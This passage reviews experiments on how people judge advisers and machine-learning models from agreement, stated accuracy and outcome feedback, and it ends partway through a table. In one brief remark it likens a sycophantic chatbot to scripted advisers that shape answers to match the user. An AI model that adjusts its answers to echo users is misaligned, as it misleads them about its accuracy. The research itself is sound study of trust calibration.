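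The results for influence were less clear. Without feedback, agreement explained 6% of the variation and accuracy explained 2% (p = 0.05). With feedback, accuracy explained 6% and agreement 1%. This difference between the groups was not statistically reliable, so the evidence that feedback changes what people learn about advisers comes mainly from the ratings.

The agreeing advisers also had more influence on the trials where they contradicted the participant, so participants were forming a lasting view of each adviser rather than simply discounting any opinion that differed from their own. This view misled them about the inaccurate but agreeing adviser, who was wrong in three out of four disagreements.

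### Agreement on confident answers

The third experiment tested whether people give more weight to agreement when they feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung analyzed 48 participants, 25 with feedback and 23 without. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. When the participant was right, the "bias-sharing" adviser agreed 80% of the time if the participant was sure and 60% if unsure. The "anti-bias" adviser reversed these rates, and the "unbiased" adviser agreed 70% of the time either way. When the participant was wrong, all three agreed 30% of the time.

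The names are a little misleading, since the bias-sharing adviser didn't repeat the participant's errors more often than the others did. The advisers' agreement rates aren't quite matched either, because people are right more often when they are sure. If they are right on 85% of their surest trials and 55% of their least sure, the bias-sharing adviser agrees with them about two percentage points more often than the anti-bias one.

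The anti-bias adviser was the most useful because she was most likely to confirm a correct answer when the participant doubted it. Her agreement on those trials was good evidence that the answer was right. Participants who received feedback rated her highest and the bias-sharing adviser lowest, and the difference between them was large.

Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, as Pescetelli and Yeung had predicted. Her lead was significant over the unbiased adviser but not over the anti-bias adviser (p = 0.07 in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction). Influence followed the same pattern. Pescetelli and Yeung had also expected the anti-bias adviser to come last, but she ranked slightly above the unbiased one.

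### Three rules for learning

Pescetelli and Yeung wrote three simple learning rules to see what could produce these patterns, and ran them on the trials that participants had experienced. Under each rule, the learner gives the adviser credit between 0 and 1 after every encounter, and the average credit is her estimate of the adviser's accuracy.

Under the accuracy rule, which needs feedback, the adviser gets 1 for being right and 0 for being wrong. Under the consensus rule, the adviser gets 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing, as if the learner were never wrong. Under the confidence rule, the adviser gets the learner's confidence in her own answer, $p$, for agreeing and $1-p$ for disagreeing. In three made-up encounters, the rules work like this:

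| Learner's confidence | Learner's answer | Adviser | Accuracy rule | Consensus rule | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | right | agrees | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 60% | wrong | disagrees | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 80% | right | disagrees | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Estimated accuracy | | | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the first experiment, where advisers also expressed confidence, "I'm sure" moved the credit further from one half than "I think" did.

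The estimate then determines how much the next piece of advice should change the learner's mind. If $\theta$ is the adviser's estimated accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{learner right} \mid \text{adviser agrees}) = \frac{p\,\theta}{p\,\theta + (1-p)(1-\theta)}.$$

A learner who is 70% sure of her answer and thinks the adviser is 80% accurate becomes 90% sure if the adviser agrees. If the adviser disagrees, her confidence falls to 37%, so she should switch answers. This calculation assumes that the learner and the adviser make errors independently, which was true only in the first experiment.

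All three rules reproduce the main result of the first experiment, so that experiment can't distinguish between them. In the second experiment, the accuracy rule distinguishes advisers only by accuracy, and the consensus rule almost only by agreement. The confidence rule distinguishes them mainly by agreement but also favors the more accurate advisers, because people are usually more confident when they are right, and the accurate advisers agreed more often on those trials. This matches the influence scores of participants without feedback. These participants' ratings showed no effect of accuracy, which is closer to the consensus rule.

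In the third experiment, only the confidence rule separates the advisers, which Pescetelli and Yeung take as their best evidence for the hypothesis. But the rule matches participants' behavior only loosely. It reliably puts the anti-bias adviser below the other two and can't reliably separate the bias-sharing adviser from the unbiased one, while participants without feedback showed a clear difference only between the bias-sharing and unbiased advisers.

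In a more direct test, Pescetelli and Yeung calculated how confident each rule implied participants without feedback should be after each piece of advice, and correlated this with the confidence they reported. Across the three experiments, the correlations were higher for the confidence rule than for the consensus rule (p = 0.009), but the choice of rule accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation in the correlations. Before applying the confidence rule, they rescaled each person's ratings to spread across the range from 50% to nearly 100%. This removes much of the difference between overconfident and cautious people, even though overconfidence can badly mislead a learner who weights agreement by confidence.

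For participants with feedback, the accuracy rule captures the strong effect of accuracy in the second experiment. It doesn't explain why they also favored agreeing advisers, or why they preferred the anti-bias adviser to equally accurate advisers in the third experiment. Pescetelli and Yeung don't present any of the rules as a full account of how participants think. The experiments give much stronger support to the claim that people without feedback learn from agreement than to the claim that they weight agreement by confidence.

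### What happens in a group

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated populations of people who advised one another. Over many rounds, each simulated person judged whether an event was type A or type B, heard someone else's view, and updated their trust in that person. When nobody was biased and there was no feedback, people trusted more skilled advisers more. People who discounted advice from those they trusted less lost less accuracy when they met a group of poor judges.

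They then gave half the population a prior leaning toward A and the other half a leaning toward B. Without feedback, people came to trust those who shared their leaning more than those who didn't, even though both halves were equally accurate. This split in trust was weaker when feedback was more frequent or the evidence was clearer.

In a further set of simulations, the simulated people could revise their leanings halfway through. If they picked advisers at random, or often received feedback, both halves of the group moved to the correct view that A and B were equally common. If they picked advisers they trusted and rarely got feedback, the leanings persisted and sometimes grew. Simulations can't show that real groups behave this way, but these show that a rule that works well for independent judges could preserve a shared mistake.

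### Choosing whom to ask

People often choose their advisers as well as deciding how far to follow them. Jaquiery and Yeung studied this choice in nine online experiments, with data collected from 360 people between September 2018 and June 2020. Participants first worked with two advisers in turn, then chose which one to hear from on each question.

Three of the experiments used the dot task without feedback, and participants had 60 trials with each adviser before choosing. In the other six, participants answered questions about twentieth-century events, such as whether Roger Bannister ran the first four-minute mile before or after a given year, and had 15 trials or fewer with each adviser. Participants received feedback during the learning phase in three of these six. The table shows how often people chose the first adviser of each pair. An asterisk marks a rate that differs reliably from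 50%.

| Pair of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57%* | 45% | 67%* |
| More agreeing or less agreeing | 61%* | 63%* | 52% |
| Agreeing or accurate | 46% | 51% | 17%* |

The first row fits the theory, including the failure in the dates task without feedback. Participants in that task got only 59% of the questions right on their own, so the two advisers' agreement rates differed by only about four percentage points, too little to detect in 15 trials. In the dot task, the difference was about eight points and participants had four times as many trials.

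In the second row, people without feedback again preferred advisers who agreed with them, this time when choosing an adviser rather than when relying on advice. The preference disappeared with feedback, but the difference between the groups with and without feedback was not significant in the dates task. It is still unclear whether outcome feedback removes the preference for agreement or only weakens it, particularly since Pescetelli and Yeung's participants kept some of it.

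The third row is a problem for the theory. In the dot task, the agreeing adviser agreed 80% of the time whether or not the participant was right, which made her about 63% accurate. The accurate adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed 63% of the time. Anyone counting agreements should have strongly preferred the agreeing adviser. The confidence rule also favors her, but by less. A participant who is 80% sure when right and 65% sure when wrong would estimate the agreeing adviser's accuracy at 65% and the accurate adviser's at 60%. But participants showed no preference on average. Some always chose the agreeing adviser, some always chose the accurate one, and the rest were spread in between.

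Jaquiery and Yeung consider several explanations for the lack of an effect. An adviser who agrees just as readily when the participant is guessing may arouse suspicion. Some people may value agreement and others accuracy, and these preferences may cancel out in the average. Or people may have formed preferences for arbitrary reasons because they couldn't tell the advisers apart. Each person took part in only one experiment, so Jaquiery and Yeung couldn't check whether someone who chose the agreeing adviser would do so again. An earlier version of the experiment, in which participants learned about both advisers at the same time, also found no effects, according to *Description of unanalysed data*, an appendix to Jaquiery's doctoral thesis.

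With feedback, people chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time, the strongest preference in the nine experiments. Ten or fifteen outcomes per adviser were enough to show which was more accurate because one adviser's dates were typically about 4 years from the truth and the other's about 16.

### Scripted advisers and real ones

The dot task gives experimenters a lot of control, but it differs from most situations in which people take advice. Participants have no prior knowledge to draw on and can't give reasons for their answers, and the software keeps everyone at the same accuracy. In real work, people differ in skill and may not know how good they are. The dates task is closer to ordinary questions, and in that task people failed to recognize the more accurate adviser without feedback.

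Pescetelli and Yeung's ratings also show only which adviser participants rated higher, not what percentage of the time they thought each adviser was right. So the ratings can't be used to test whether people who only count agreements underestimate good advisers, as the agreement formula predicts.

The advisers in the later experiments were also artificial because the program checked the participant's answer before deciding what the adviser would say, and this affects what the results mean. A human colleague giving an independent opinion couldn't match someone's errors so precisely, though one who had read the same news or had the same training would come closer. A fixed predictive model doesn't respond to the user's answer either, but it can still share the user's errors if it learned from similar judgments. A sycophantic chatbot is more like the scripted adviser because it adjusts its answers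 to the user's.

People may also expect different things from a machine than from a human adviser. They might assume that software is objective, or give up on it after one obvious mistake that they would forgive in a person. These participants also compared several advisers, whereas someone using a model at work often has only one. Lu and Yin's speed-dating experiments tested whether agreement has the same effect when the advice comes from a machine.

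## Experiments with predictive models when outcomes are withheld or summarised

In 2021, Lu and Yin ran three experiments in which a machine learning model gave advice and participants saw either no outcome feedback or one overall accuracy figure. It was hard to make a model agree with people more often without also making it more accurate. Unlike Pescetelli and Yeung, Lu and Yin fixed every prediction in advance, so they had to know beforehand how most people would answer.

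Lu and Yin ran a pilot study to find which speed dates people judged with high or low confidence. They recruited 315 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker judged 20 dates, drawn at random from a set of 214, and rated their confidence in each prediction. Lu and Yin labelled the quarter of dates with the most confident predictions as high-confidence cases and the quarter with the least confident predictions as low-confidence cases. Most people were wrong on some of the high-confidence cases, perhaps because they misjudged which facts matter or human behavior is hard to predict.

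### Agreement with accuracy held fixed

The first experiment had 301 participants. Its opening phase used 20 high-confidence cases on which at least 80% of pilot participants had given the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of them and wrong on 6.

Lu and Yin started with a model that copied the majority on all 20 cases, so it was right 70% of the time. Then they flipped some of its predictions in pairs. Flipping a prediction on a case that the majority got right makes the model wrong there, and flipping one on a case that the majority got wrong makes the model right. One flip of each kind therefore lowers agreement by two cases and leaves accuracy unchanged. Three pairs of flips gave the second model, and six pairs gave the third:

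| Model | Agrees when majority is right | Agrees when majority is wrong | Agreement with majority | Accuracy | Participants' actual agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Medium agreement | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| Low agreement | 8 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 40% | 70% | 45% |

When a person and a model are each right 70% of the time, the agreement formula gives the same three rates, one each for sharing all, half or none of their errors. The low-agreement model is complementary because it is right on every case the majority gets wrong. The last column differs from the design because individual participants didn't always answer like the majority.

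Lu and Yin chose the flips so that each model also predicted "yes" for 14 of the 20 dates, which kept one model from seeming more optimistic than another. They wrote the predictions by hand instead of training models. They argue that real models could behave this way, because equally accurate models for the same problem sometimes make very different predictions.

After the 20 cases, participants who had agreed with their model more often gave higher estimates of its accuracy. They also rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable, and reported more faith and trust in it (p < 0.001 for every measure). Lu and Yin report the statistical test for the accuracy estimates but not the average estimates, so it isn't clear whether people overrated models that agreed with them more, underrated models that agreed less, or did both.

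Reliance changed in the same direction. The second phase used ten low-confidence cases, and the advice was again right 70% of the time. The groups differed in agreement fraction (p = 0.027) and switch fraction (p = 0.006). Lu and Yin measured effect size with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. Comparing the low-agreement and high-agreement groups, d was 0.34 for agreement fraction and 0.49 for switch fraction. The medium group fell in between and didn't differ reliably from either.

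People whose model agreed with them more often relied on it more by both measures, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Lu and Yin report a significant difference in switch fraction when the model was right (p = 0.005) and in agreement fraction when it was wrong (p = 0.008). But the model was right on 70% of the ten cases, so each participant had only three chances to follow a bad recommendation.

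Participants may have reasoned quite well from an overestimate of their own accuracy. Suppose someone thinks she is right on 90% of the cases she feels sure about, and that her errors and the model's are independent. With the agreement rates in the table, she would estimate the low-agreement model's accuracy at 43%, the medium one's at 72% and the high one's at 100%. Her 90% is too high, since the majority was right on only 70% of these cases, but she couldn't discover this without seeing outcomes.

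Participants also formed their opinion of the model on cases where they felt sure and applied it to cases where they didn't. Lu and Yin list this as a separate risk, because real models often perform unevenly across different types of data.

### One accuracy figure after twenty cases

For the second experiment, Lu and Yin recruited 466 new participants and gave them the same 30 dates. This time, everyone saw a screen between the two phases that gave the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases. The figure was either 50% or 80%, and the model agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the cases. Combining these gave four models:

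| Accuracy on the screen | Agreement with majority | Agrees when majority is right | Agrees when majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 13 of 14 | 3 of 6 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 of 14 | 0 of 6 |
| 50% | 80% | 10 of 14 | 6 of 6 |
| 50% | 50% | 7 of 14 | 3 of 6 |

Participants who saw the 80% figure relied on the model more than those who saw 50% (p < 0.001 on both measures, with d = 0.39 for agreement fraction and 0.32 for switch fraction). The agreement rate had no significant overall effect on either measure, although Lu and Yin had predicted that, even after seeing the figure, people would rely more on models that agreed with them more often.

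The two signals interacted (p = 0.029 for switch fraction). Agreement made little difference when the model was 50% accurate, but when it was 80% accurate, people switched to its answers somewhat less often if it had agreed with them a lot. A direct comparison of the two 80% groups was not significant (p = 0.166), so this reversal may be due to chance.

Lu and Yin suggest that participants were also judging their own skill. The screen showed the model's accuracy but not the participant's own. Someone who had disagreed with the model on half the cases, and then read that it was right on 80%, had reason to doubt her own judgement and defer to the model, while someone who had agreed with it on most cases did not.

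This inference is sound, because a person who agrees with a model that is 80% accurate on half of cases is right on between 30% and 70% of them. If she agrees with it on 80% of cases, she is right on between 60% and 100%. But Lu and Yin didn't ask participants in this experiment to estimate their own accuracy, so it didn't test the explanation.

Participants who saw the 80% figure didn't rely more on the agreeing model, but they still rated it as more competent, reliable and understandable. So the figure seems to have removed the effect of agreement on people's reliance on the model, but not on their opinion of it. After the 50% figure, people thought poorly of the model whether or not it had agreed with them.

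Agreement could still have a small effect when people see a summary figure, and this experiment could have missed it. It had 466 participants, and its agreement rates were designed to be only 30 points apart, compared with 60 points between the extremes of the first experiment. The experiment does show that the summary figure had a clear effect, while Lu and Yin detected no effect from a 30-point difference in agreement.

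People could also give such a figure too much weight. A model that is right 70% of the time in the long run will get 16 or more of 20 cases right nearly a quarter of the time, showing users an accuracy of at least 80%. Lu and Yin warn that people who rely on a figure from so few cases may misjudge the model and overlook useful evidence in the pattern of agreement.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

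In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach studied whether people still care about the accuracy a developer claims once they have seen how the model does in practice. Their three large experiments also used speed-dating data.

In these experiments, "observed accuracy" refers only to the accuracy shown on a single summary screen. Participants judged 20 dates with the model, saw a screen giving their own accuracy and the model's, and then judged 20 more dates. They got no other feedback.

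The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some read in the instructions that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large data set, and saw this figure again next to every prediction. Others saw no figure. The claims were true because Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach had built four models and tested them on 500 other speed daters. They picked dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so every participant saw identical advice. The feedback screen then showed everyone an observed accuracy of 80%.

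Before the screen, people relied more on models with a higher stated accuracy. The stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch fraction and 3.6% in agreement fraction. The main difference was between models with stated accuracies of 90% or 95% and the rest. People who saw no stated accuracy followed the model about as often as those who saw 60% or 70%. After the screen, the stated accuracy still had a significant effect, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switch fraction and 0.7% in agreement fraction. Paying half of the participants ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

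An ideal learner might have relied more on the stated accuracy than participants did. If she knew that the figure came from 500 cases and believed the new cases were of the same kind, then under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, seeing 16 successes in 20 would move her estimate only from 90% to 89.6%, or from 60% to 60.8%. Participants knew only that the data set was "large", and may have doubted that it resembled the dates they saw. That doubt would be reasonable, since models often do worse in use than in testing.

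The second experiment (757 people) used more extreme observed accuracies. When the observed accuracy was 100%, people still relied more on a model with a stated accuracy of 90% than on one with 60%. When it was 55%, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. In the third experiment (1,042 people), the stated accuracy was 50% or 90% and the observed accuracy was 55%, 80% or 100%. Everyone then saw the same advice in the second half. People relied more on models with a higher observed accuracy, whatever the stated accuracy, and the effect on switch fraction was significant (p < 0.001). With this wider gap between stated accuracies, the stated accuracy affected reliance even when the observed accuracy was 55%. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach think this effect was not detected in the second experiment because 60% and 90% were too close together.

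Between the two halves of the first experiment, individuals' reliance on the model rose on average in every group, including those whose model had done worse than its stated accuracy of 90% or 95%. This fits better with people comparing the model's observed accuracy with their own than with people mainly comparing it with the stated figure, which should have reduced reliance in those groups. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model, so almost everyone learned that it was better than they were.

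This analysis was exploratory and lacked a comparison group, because all participants saw the feedback screen. Some of the rise could have come from participants growing used to the model. The second experiment also had an exception, in which participants who scored below 55% didn't rely more on a model with a stated accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 55%. They may have lost confidence in the model because it fell so far short of its stated accuracy.

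Later research broadly agrees that accuracy figures matter. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested the effect of the model's confidence in each prediction as well as its stated and observed accuracy. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), the confidence scores had minimal impact on trust, while both kinds of accuracy had more.

But people can rely on a model more after seeing its accuracy and still overrule it too often. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had historically been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the system's answer. If the system was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, they would have gained about three times as much by always accepting its answer.

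### Agreement when people feel sure or unsure

In Lu and Yin's first two experiments, people felt sure about every case in the opening phase. Their third experiment, with 402 participants and no feedback, varied how sure people felt. Under Pescetelli and Yeung's confidence rule, people's trust in a model should rise more when it agrees with them on a case they feel sure about, and fall more when it disagrees.

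Each participant judged 12 dates in the opening phase. The model agreed with the majority on eight and contradicted it on four, and it was right on ten of the 12. Two of the eight agreements were on the same dates for everyone. For the other six, half the participants got high-confidence cases and the other half got low-confidence cases. Lu and Yin varied the four disagreements in the same way, which made four groups. This time, they also asked people to guess their own accuracy.

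The groups should have agreed with the model equally often, but they didn't:

| Cases where the model agrees with the majority | Cases where it contradicts the majority | Average agreements out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | High confidence | 7.46 |
| High confidence | Low confidence | 8.27 |
| Low confidence | High confidence | 6.61 |
| Low confidence | Low confidence | 7.33 |

The design makes such an imbalance likely. On a low-confidence case, many people give the minority answer, so they disagree with the model when it matches the majority and agree with it when it doesn't. Lu and Yin therefore analyzed only the 308 people with eight or fewer agreements, the widest range in which the groups no longer differed significantly, and left out the other 94.

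Among those 308 people, confidence on the cases where they agreed with the model and confidence on the cases where they disagreed interacted in their effect on reliance (p = 0.027 for agreement fraction and 0.006 for switch fraction). People who had agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about relied on it less if it had also contradicted them on such cases (d = 0.28 and 0.27). For people who had agreed with it mostly on low-confidence cases, confidence on the disagreements made no significant difference. Under the confidence rule, each factor should matter separately. Lu and Yin had also predicted this, but the data supported neither of their two hypotheses.

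The participants' guesses about accuracy may explain this. People who had agreed with the model on low-confidence cases tended to think it was less accurate, but they also rated their own accuracy lower. The difference between the two guesses followed the same crossing pattern as reliance. This fits Lu and Yin's suggestion that people in the second experiment also followed the model according to how much better than themselves they thought it was. Lu and Yin also speculate that people treat a disagreement on a high-confidence case as an obvious mistake by the model, and that people who agree with a model on cases they find difficult feel that it thinks as they do.

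Leaving out a quarter of the sample weakens all of this evidence. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the number of agreements, counted later, depended partly on a person's group, so excluding people based on it removes different kinds of people from different groups. The second group in the table averaged 8.27 agreements, so a limit of eight probably removed far more people from it than from the third group, which averaged 6.61.

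The people left in the second group had matched the majority unusually rarely. Some may have been careless, and careless people may also accept advice more readily. That would make the second group appear to rely on the model more than the first, which is the main difference Lu and Yin found. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment can't rule it out. Keeping everyone in the analysis would have left a different problem, because the second group had also agreed with the model most often. A nonsignificant difference in agreement among 308 people doesn't mean that the groups agreed equally often, since a smaller sample makes any remaining difference harder to detect.

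The interaction is therefore only tentative evidence about how people use their confidence. It is worth testing in another experiment, ideally one in which a program fixes each person's agreements with the model exactly.

### An experiment that found little effect

A year later, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues reported a different result in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022). They tested whether homophily, the tendency to favor people who resemble oneself, also leads people to defer more to a model that tends to agree with them. Participants read descriptions of criminal defendants sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006 and predicted whether each defendant would be re-arrested within three years.

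Fogliato and colleagues trained two models that were equally accurate (66%) but sometimes made opposite predictions. They sorted the cases into easy ones, on which both models were confident and most people gave the same answer, and hard ones, on which the models disagreed and people were split. In the first phase, each participant judged ten hard cases and five easy ones. The program varied agreement only on the hard cases. After each prediction, it showed advice from either the model that agreed with the participant or the one that disagreed, so that the advice matched the participant's prediction on one, five or nine of the ten.

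Participants saw the model's estimated probability of re-arrest as well as its yes-or-no prediction. They also read that the advice came from a well-calibrated model, meaning that about 70% of the defendants it gives a 70% chance of re-arrest are re-arrested. Both models were well calibrated, but the predictions a participant saw might not have been, because the program chose between the models based on that participant's answers.

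After the first phase, everyone judged 15 more cases with advice from one of the two models. Half the participants received case-by-case feedback, but only in the first phase. Three payment schemes rewarded correct predictions of re-arrest and of no re-arrest differently, but the choice of scheme had no detectable effect. The three levels of agreement, three payment schemes and two feedback conditions made 18 groups. Fogliato and colleagues recruited 862 people and kept the 493 who passed strict attention checks.

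Agreement in the first phase had almost no effect on agreement fraction in the second phase. Without feedback, people who had agreed with the model on five hard cases had a switch fraction 0.09 higher than those who had agreed on one, but this was not quite significant even in a one-sided test (p < 0.07). On hard cases alone, the same difference was significant on all three measures of reliance. Reliance didn't rise further for people who had agreed with the model on nine cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people whose model agreed with them most found it redundant, while those whose model agreed with them least thought it made too many errors.

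Without feedback, participants who had agreed with the model on five hard cases rated their confidence in their own predictions 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had agreed on one (p < 0.01). Those who had agreed on nine rated it another 0.17 points higher, but this difference was not significant by the usual standard. With feedback, agreement had no detectable effect on confidence.

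Reliance may have barely changed because frequent agreement with a model can raise a person's opinion of both the model and herself. When they next disagree, she has more reason to follow the model but also more reason to keep her own answer. Fogliato and colleagues didn't ask participants to estimate the model's accuracy and their own, so this account has not been tested. It would fit with Lu and Yin's second and third experiments, where people's view of their own skill also seemed to matter.

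### What the two designs leave undecided

Fogliato and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Lu and Yin's, which is true only of the experiment in which people saw an accuracy figure. In the experiment without any feedback, agreement raised reliance. The designs differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Lu and Yin, first experiment | Fogliato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
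| Cases where agreement varied | 20 on which people felt sure | 10 on which people were split |
| What the model showed | Yes or no | Yes or no, with a probability |
| What people knew about the model | Nothing about its performance | That it was well calibrated |
| How the program set agreement | From the majority's answers | From each participant's own answer |
| People per group | About 100 | About 27 |
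| Measured on | 10 low-confidence cases | 8 hard and 7 easy cases |

The kind of case may matter most. Participants in the re-arrest study got only 45% of the hard cases right, slightly worse than guessing, so their agreement with a model there carried almost no information about its accuracy, and a learner who knew this would ignore it. But participants felt only slightly less sure on the hard cases, rating their certainty at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 on the easy ones. Someone who weighted agreement by confidence, without knowing how often she was wrong, should still have given these agreements considerable weight. The small effect on reliance therefore fits the confidence rule less neatly than the design would suggest.

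The claim about calibration may also have led people to rely less on agreement, since people who already trust a model's probabilities don't need to work out its accuracy for themselves. The probabilities might also have helped them decide case by case, as Zhang and colleagues found in 2020. But confidence scores had only a weak effect in later work by Rechkemmer and Yin, which makes it less likely that showing a probability was enough to stop people relying on agreement.

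Fogliato and colleagues may also have missed a real effect by chance, though this is less likely than it seems from the 27 people in each of their 18 groups. They analyzed the payment schemes together, which leaves about 82 people for each combination of agreement and feedback. Comparing two groups of that size would have about an 88% probability of detecting an effect as large as the one Lu and Yin found for switch fraction (d = 0.49), versus about 44% with 27 people per group. For the smaller effect on agreement fraction (d = 0.34), the probability with 82 people per group would be about 59%. Fogliato and colleagues note that small effects and a limited sample may explain their null results.

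A single experiment could separate these explanations by varying whether people feel sure about the cases and whether they see probabilities, while keeping the task and model the same. No one seems to have run this experiment yet or directly replicated either study from 2025 or 2026.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people used an AI system that analysed different kinds of input separately and showed whether the analyses agreed with each other, rather than with the user. People followed its advice more when the analyses agreed, although the system was right 75% of the time either way. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw human peers' opinions alongside a model's advice relied on the model less, especially if the peers often disagreed with it. As a result, they accepted less bad advice but also rejected more good advice.

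### Reliance after case-by-case feedback

In the re-arrest study, feedback had a clearer effect than agreement, and it made people rely on the model less. Among those who had agreed with the model on only one hard case, the agreement fraction in the second phase was 0.76 without feedback and 0.66 with it (p < 0.04). The pattern was the same in the other groups and on the other measures of reliance.

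The practice cases may explain this. The two models made opposite predictions on every hard case, so exactly one of them was right each time. Since participants were right on 45% of these cases, the model they saw must have been right on roughly half of them, whatever its agreement rate. People with feedback therefore saw it get about five of the ten hard cases wrong. That is much less accurate than its 66% on the full test data, so it was sensible for them to lower their opinion of it.

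Relying less on the model did not necessarily improve participants' predictions. Their own predictions were right on fewer than half of the hard cases. On the easy cases, the model gave each defendant a probability above 70% or below 30%, so if calibrated it should be right at least 70% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time on their own. They had little to gain by overruling the model on either kind of case. Feedback showed them the model's errors, but to use it well they also had to keep track of their own.

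Fogliato and colleagues gave everyone models of the same quality, so their experiment can't show whether feedback helps people tell a good model from a bad one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied the quality of the assistants. Without feedback, people relied equally on helpful and unhelpful assistants, even though they rated the unhelpful ones as less persuasive and more deceptive. Their estimates of how often an assistant was wrong matched its quality only when they received feedback.

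## Experiments with outcome feedback after every decision

Fogliato and colleagues measured reliance after feedback had ended, so their experiment shows people's final reliance but not how it developed. Other researchers asked people to rate their trust in a model, or to estimate its accuracy, after every outcome. An ideal learner in these experiments would only need to count the model's successes and failures, and the participants' answers show how closely they came to doing so.

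### Trust over thirty trials

In *Trust and Reliance Based on System Accuracy* (Yu, Taib and colleagues, 2016), 22 students and IT professionals inspected drinking glasses on a simulated production line. They decided whether to pass or examine each glass before seeing it, and a red light came on if an automatic monitor judged it faulty. After each decision, the program showed the glass's real condition, added or deducted an imaginary $100, and asked for a trust rating from 1 to 7.

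Each participant worked with four monitors, for 30 glasses each, and knew when a new monitor was starting. The first monitor was always right. The others were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and came in random order, with their errors scattered at random. Yu and colleagues excluded one participant who had used only the extreme ratings. They rescaled each remaining participant's ratings so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, then averaged them in blocks of five trials.

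Trust in the three imperfect monitors started at about 0.6. Yu, Conway and colleagues, in *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), report when it settled:

| Monitor's accuracy | Average trust settled after | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 trials | Rose to 1 |
| 90% | 20 to 25 trials | Rose to a high level |
| 80% | 20 to 25 trials | Rose slightly |
| 70% | 26 trials | Fell to about 0.33 |

The two papers report the same task, number of analyzed participants, and test statistic for final trust. They almost certainly describe one experiment, so the second doesn't replicate the first.

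Final trust followed the order of the monitors' accuracies, and in the 2017 paper the two correlate at 0.9996, but that correlation comes from only four group averages and would be just as high if individuals had varied a lot. Pairwise tests found a difference in trust between the 80% and 70% monitors, but not between the perfect and 90% monitors or the 90% and 80% monitors. An ideal learner who began by expecting 80% accuracy, and gave that expectation as much weight as 10 observed cases, would finish with estimates of 95%, 87.5%, 80% and 72.5%, which also lie on a straight line. The ratings can't show whether participants' estimates were that accurate, because a trust of 0.33 is a position between a person's own lowest and highest ratings. Everyone had also just used a perfect monitor, which may have made the later ones look worse.

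Reliance changed much less than trust. For all four monitors, participants followed the advice more than 90% of the time, and by the end only the 70% monitor differed reliably from the perfect one. Yu and colleagues conclude that people have a threshold of acceptable accuracy between 70% and 80%. But these participants had no information except the light. If good and faulty glasses were about equally common, following a 70% monitor every time was the best policy, because overruling it would be right only 30% of the time. The threshold might differ for people who can judge the glass for themselves.

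Later studies found the same general pattern. In Yu et al. (2019), people's trust started at different levels and came close to the system's accuracy after a series of interactions. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), one of the few established findings is that trust rises after a system succeeds and falls after it fails. But individuals differ greatly from the average curve. *Do I Trust a Machine?*, a 2018 chapter by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues on the same kind of monitor, describes two groups of users who behaved differently. Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people carry out a simulated surveillance task with an automated threat detector and sorted them into three types by how their trust changed.

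### Reports that don't move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people each did ten trials in each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning travel, and answering questions about images. On each trial, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, and learned whether it was correct. Instead of rating their trust in the AI, they then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, so its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks.

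To judge these reports, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly each person held their starting belief. Before each task, they asked people how accurate they would expect the AI to be after a single correct answer or a single error. Suppose someone expects the AI to be right 70% of the time and says that one error would lower her expectation to 60%. Under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, her starting belief has the same weight as six observed cases, because (6 × 0.7)/(6 + 1) = 0.6. The rule then gives a benchmark for how far her belief should move after each outcome. Of the 720 combinations of person and task, 440 had answers coherent enough for this calculation. For another 216, the researchers assumed a weight of ten cases.

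Participants updated in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark. Psychologists call this conservatism and observed it long before anyone studied AI advice. Here it may not mean that people learn slowly, because the benchmark depends on people's predictions of their own reactions. Someone who overestimates how strongly she would react to one error will look conservative later.

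Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, went back to the same data and found that the average hides two very different kinds of trial. On 67.3% of trials, the reported belief didn't change at all, and on 76.4% it changed by less than five points. They then recalculated the slope, which is how far reports moved for each point that the benchmark moved:

| Trials included | Slope |
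|---|---|
| All trials with a benchmark | 0.494 |
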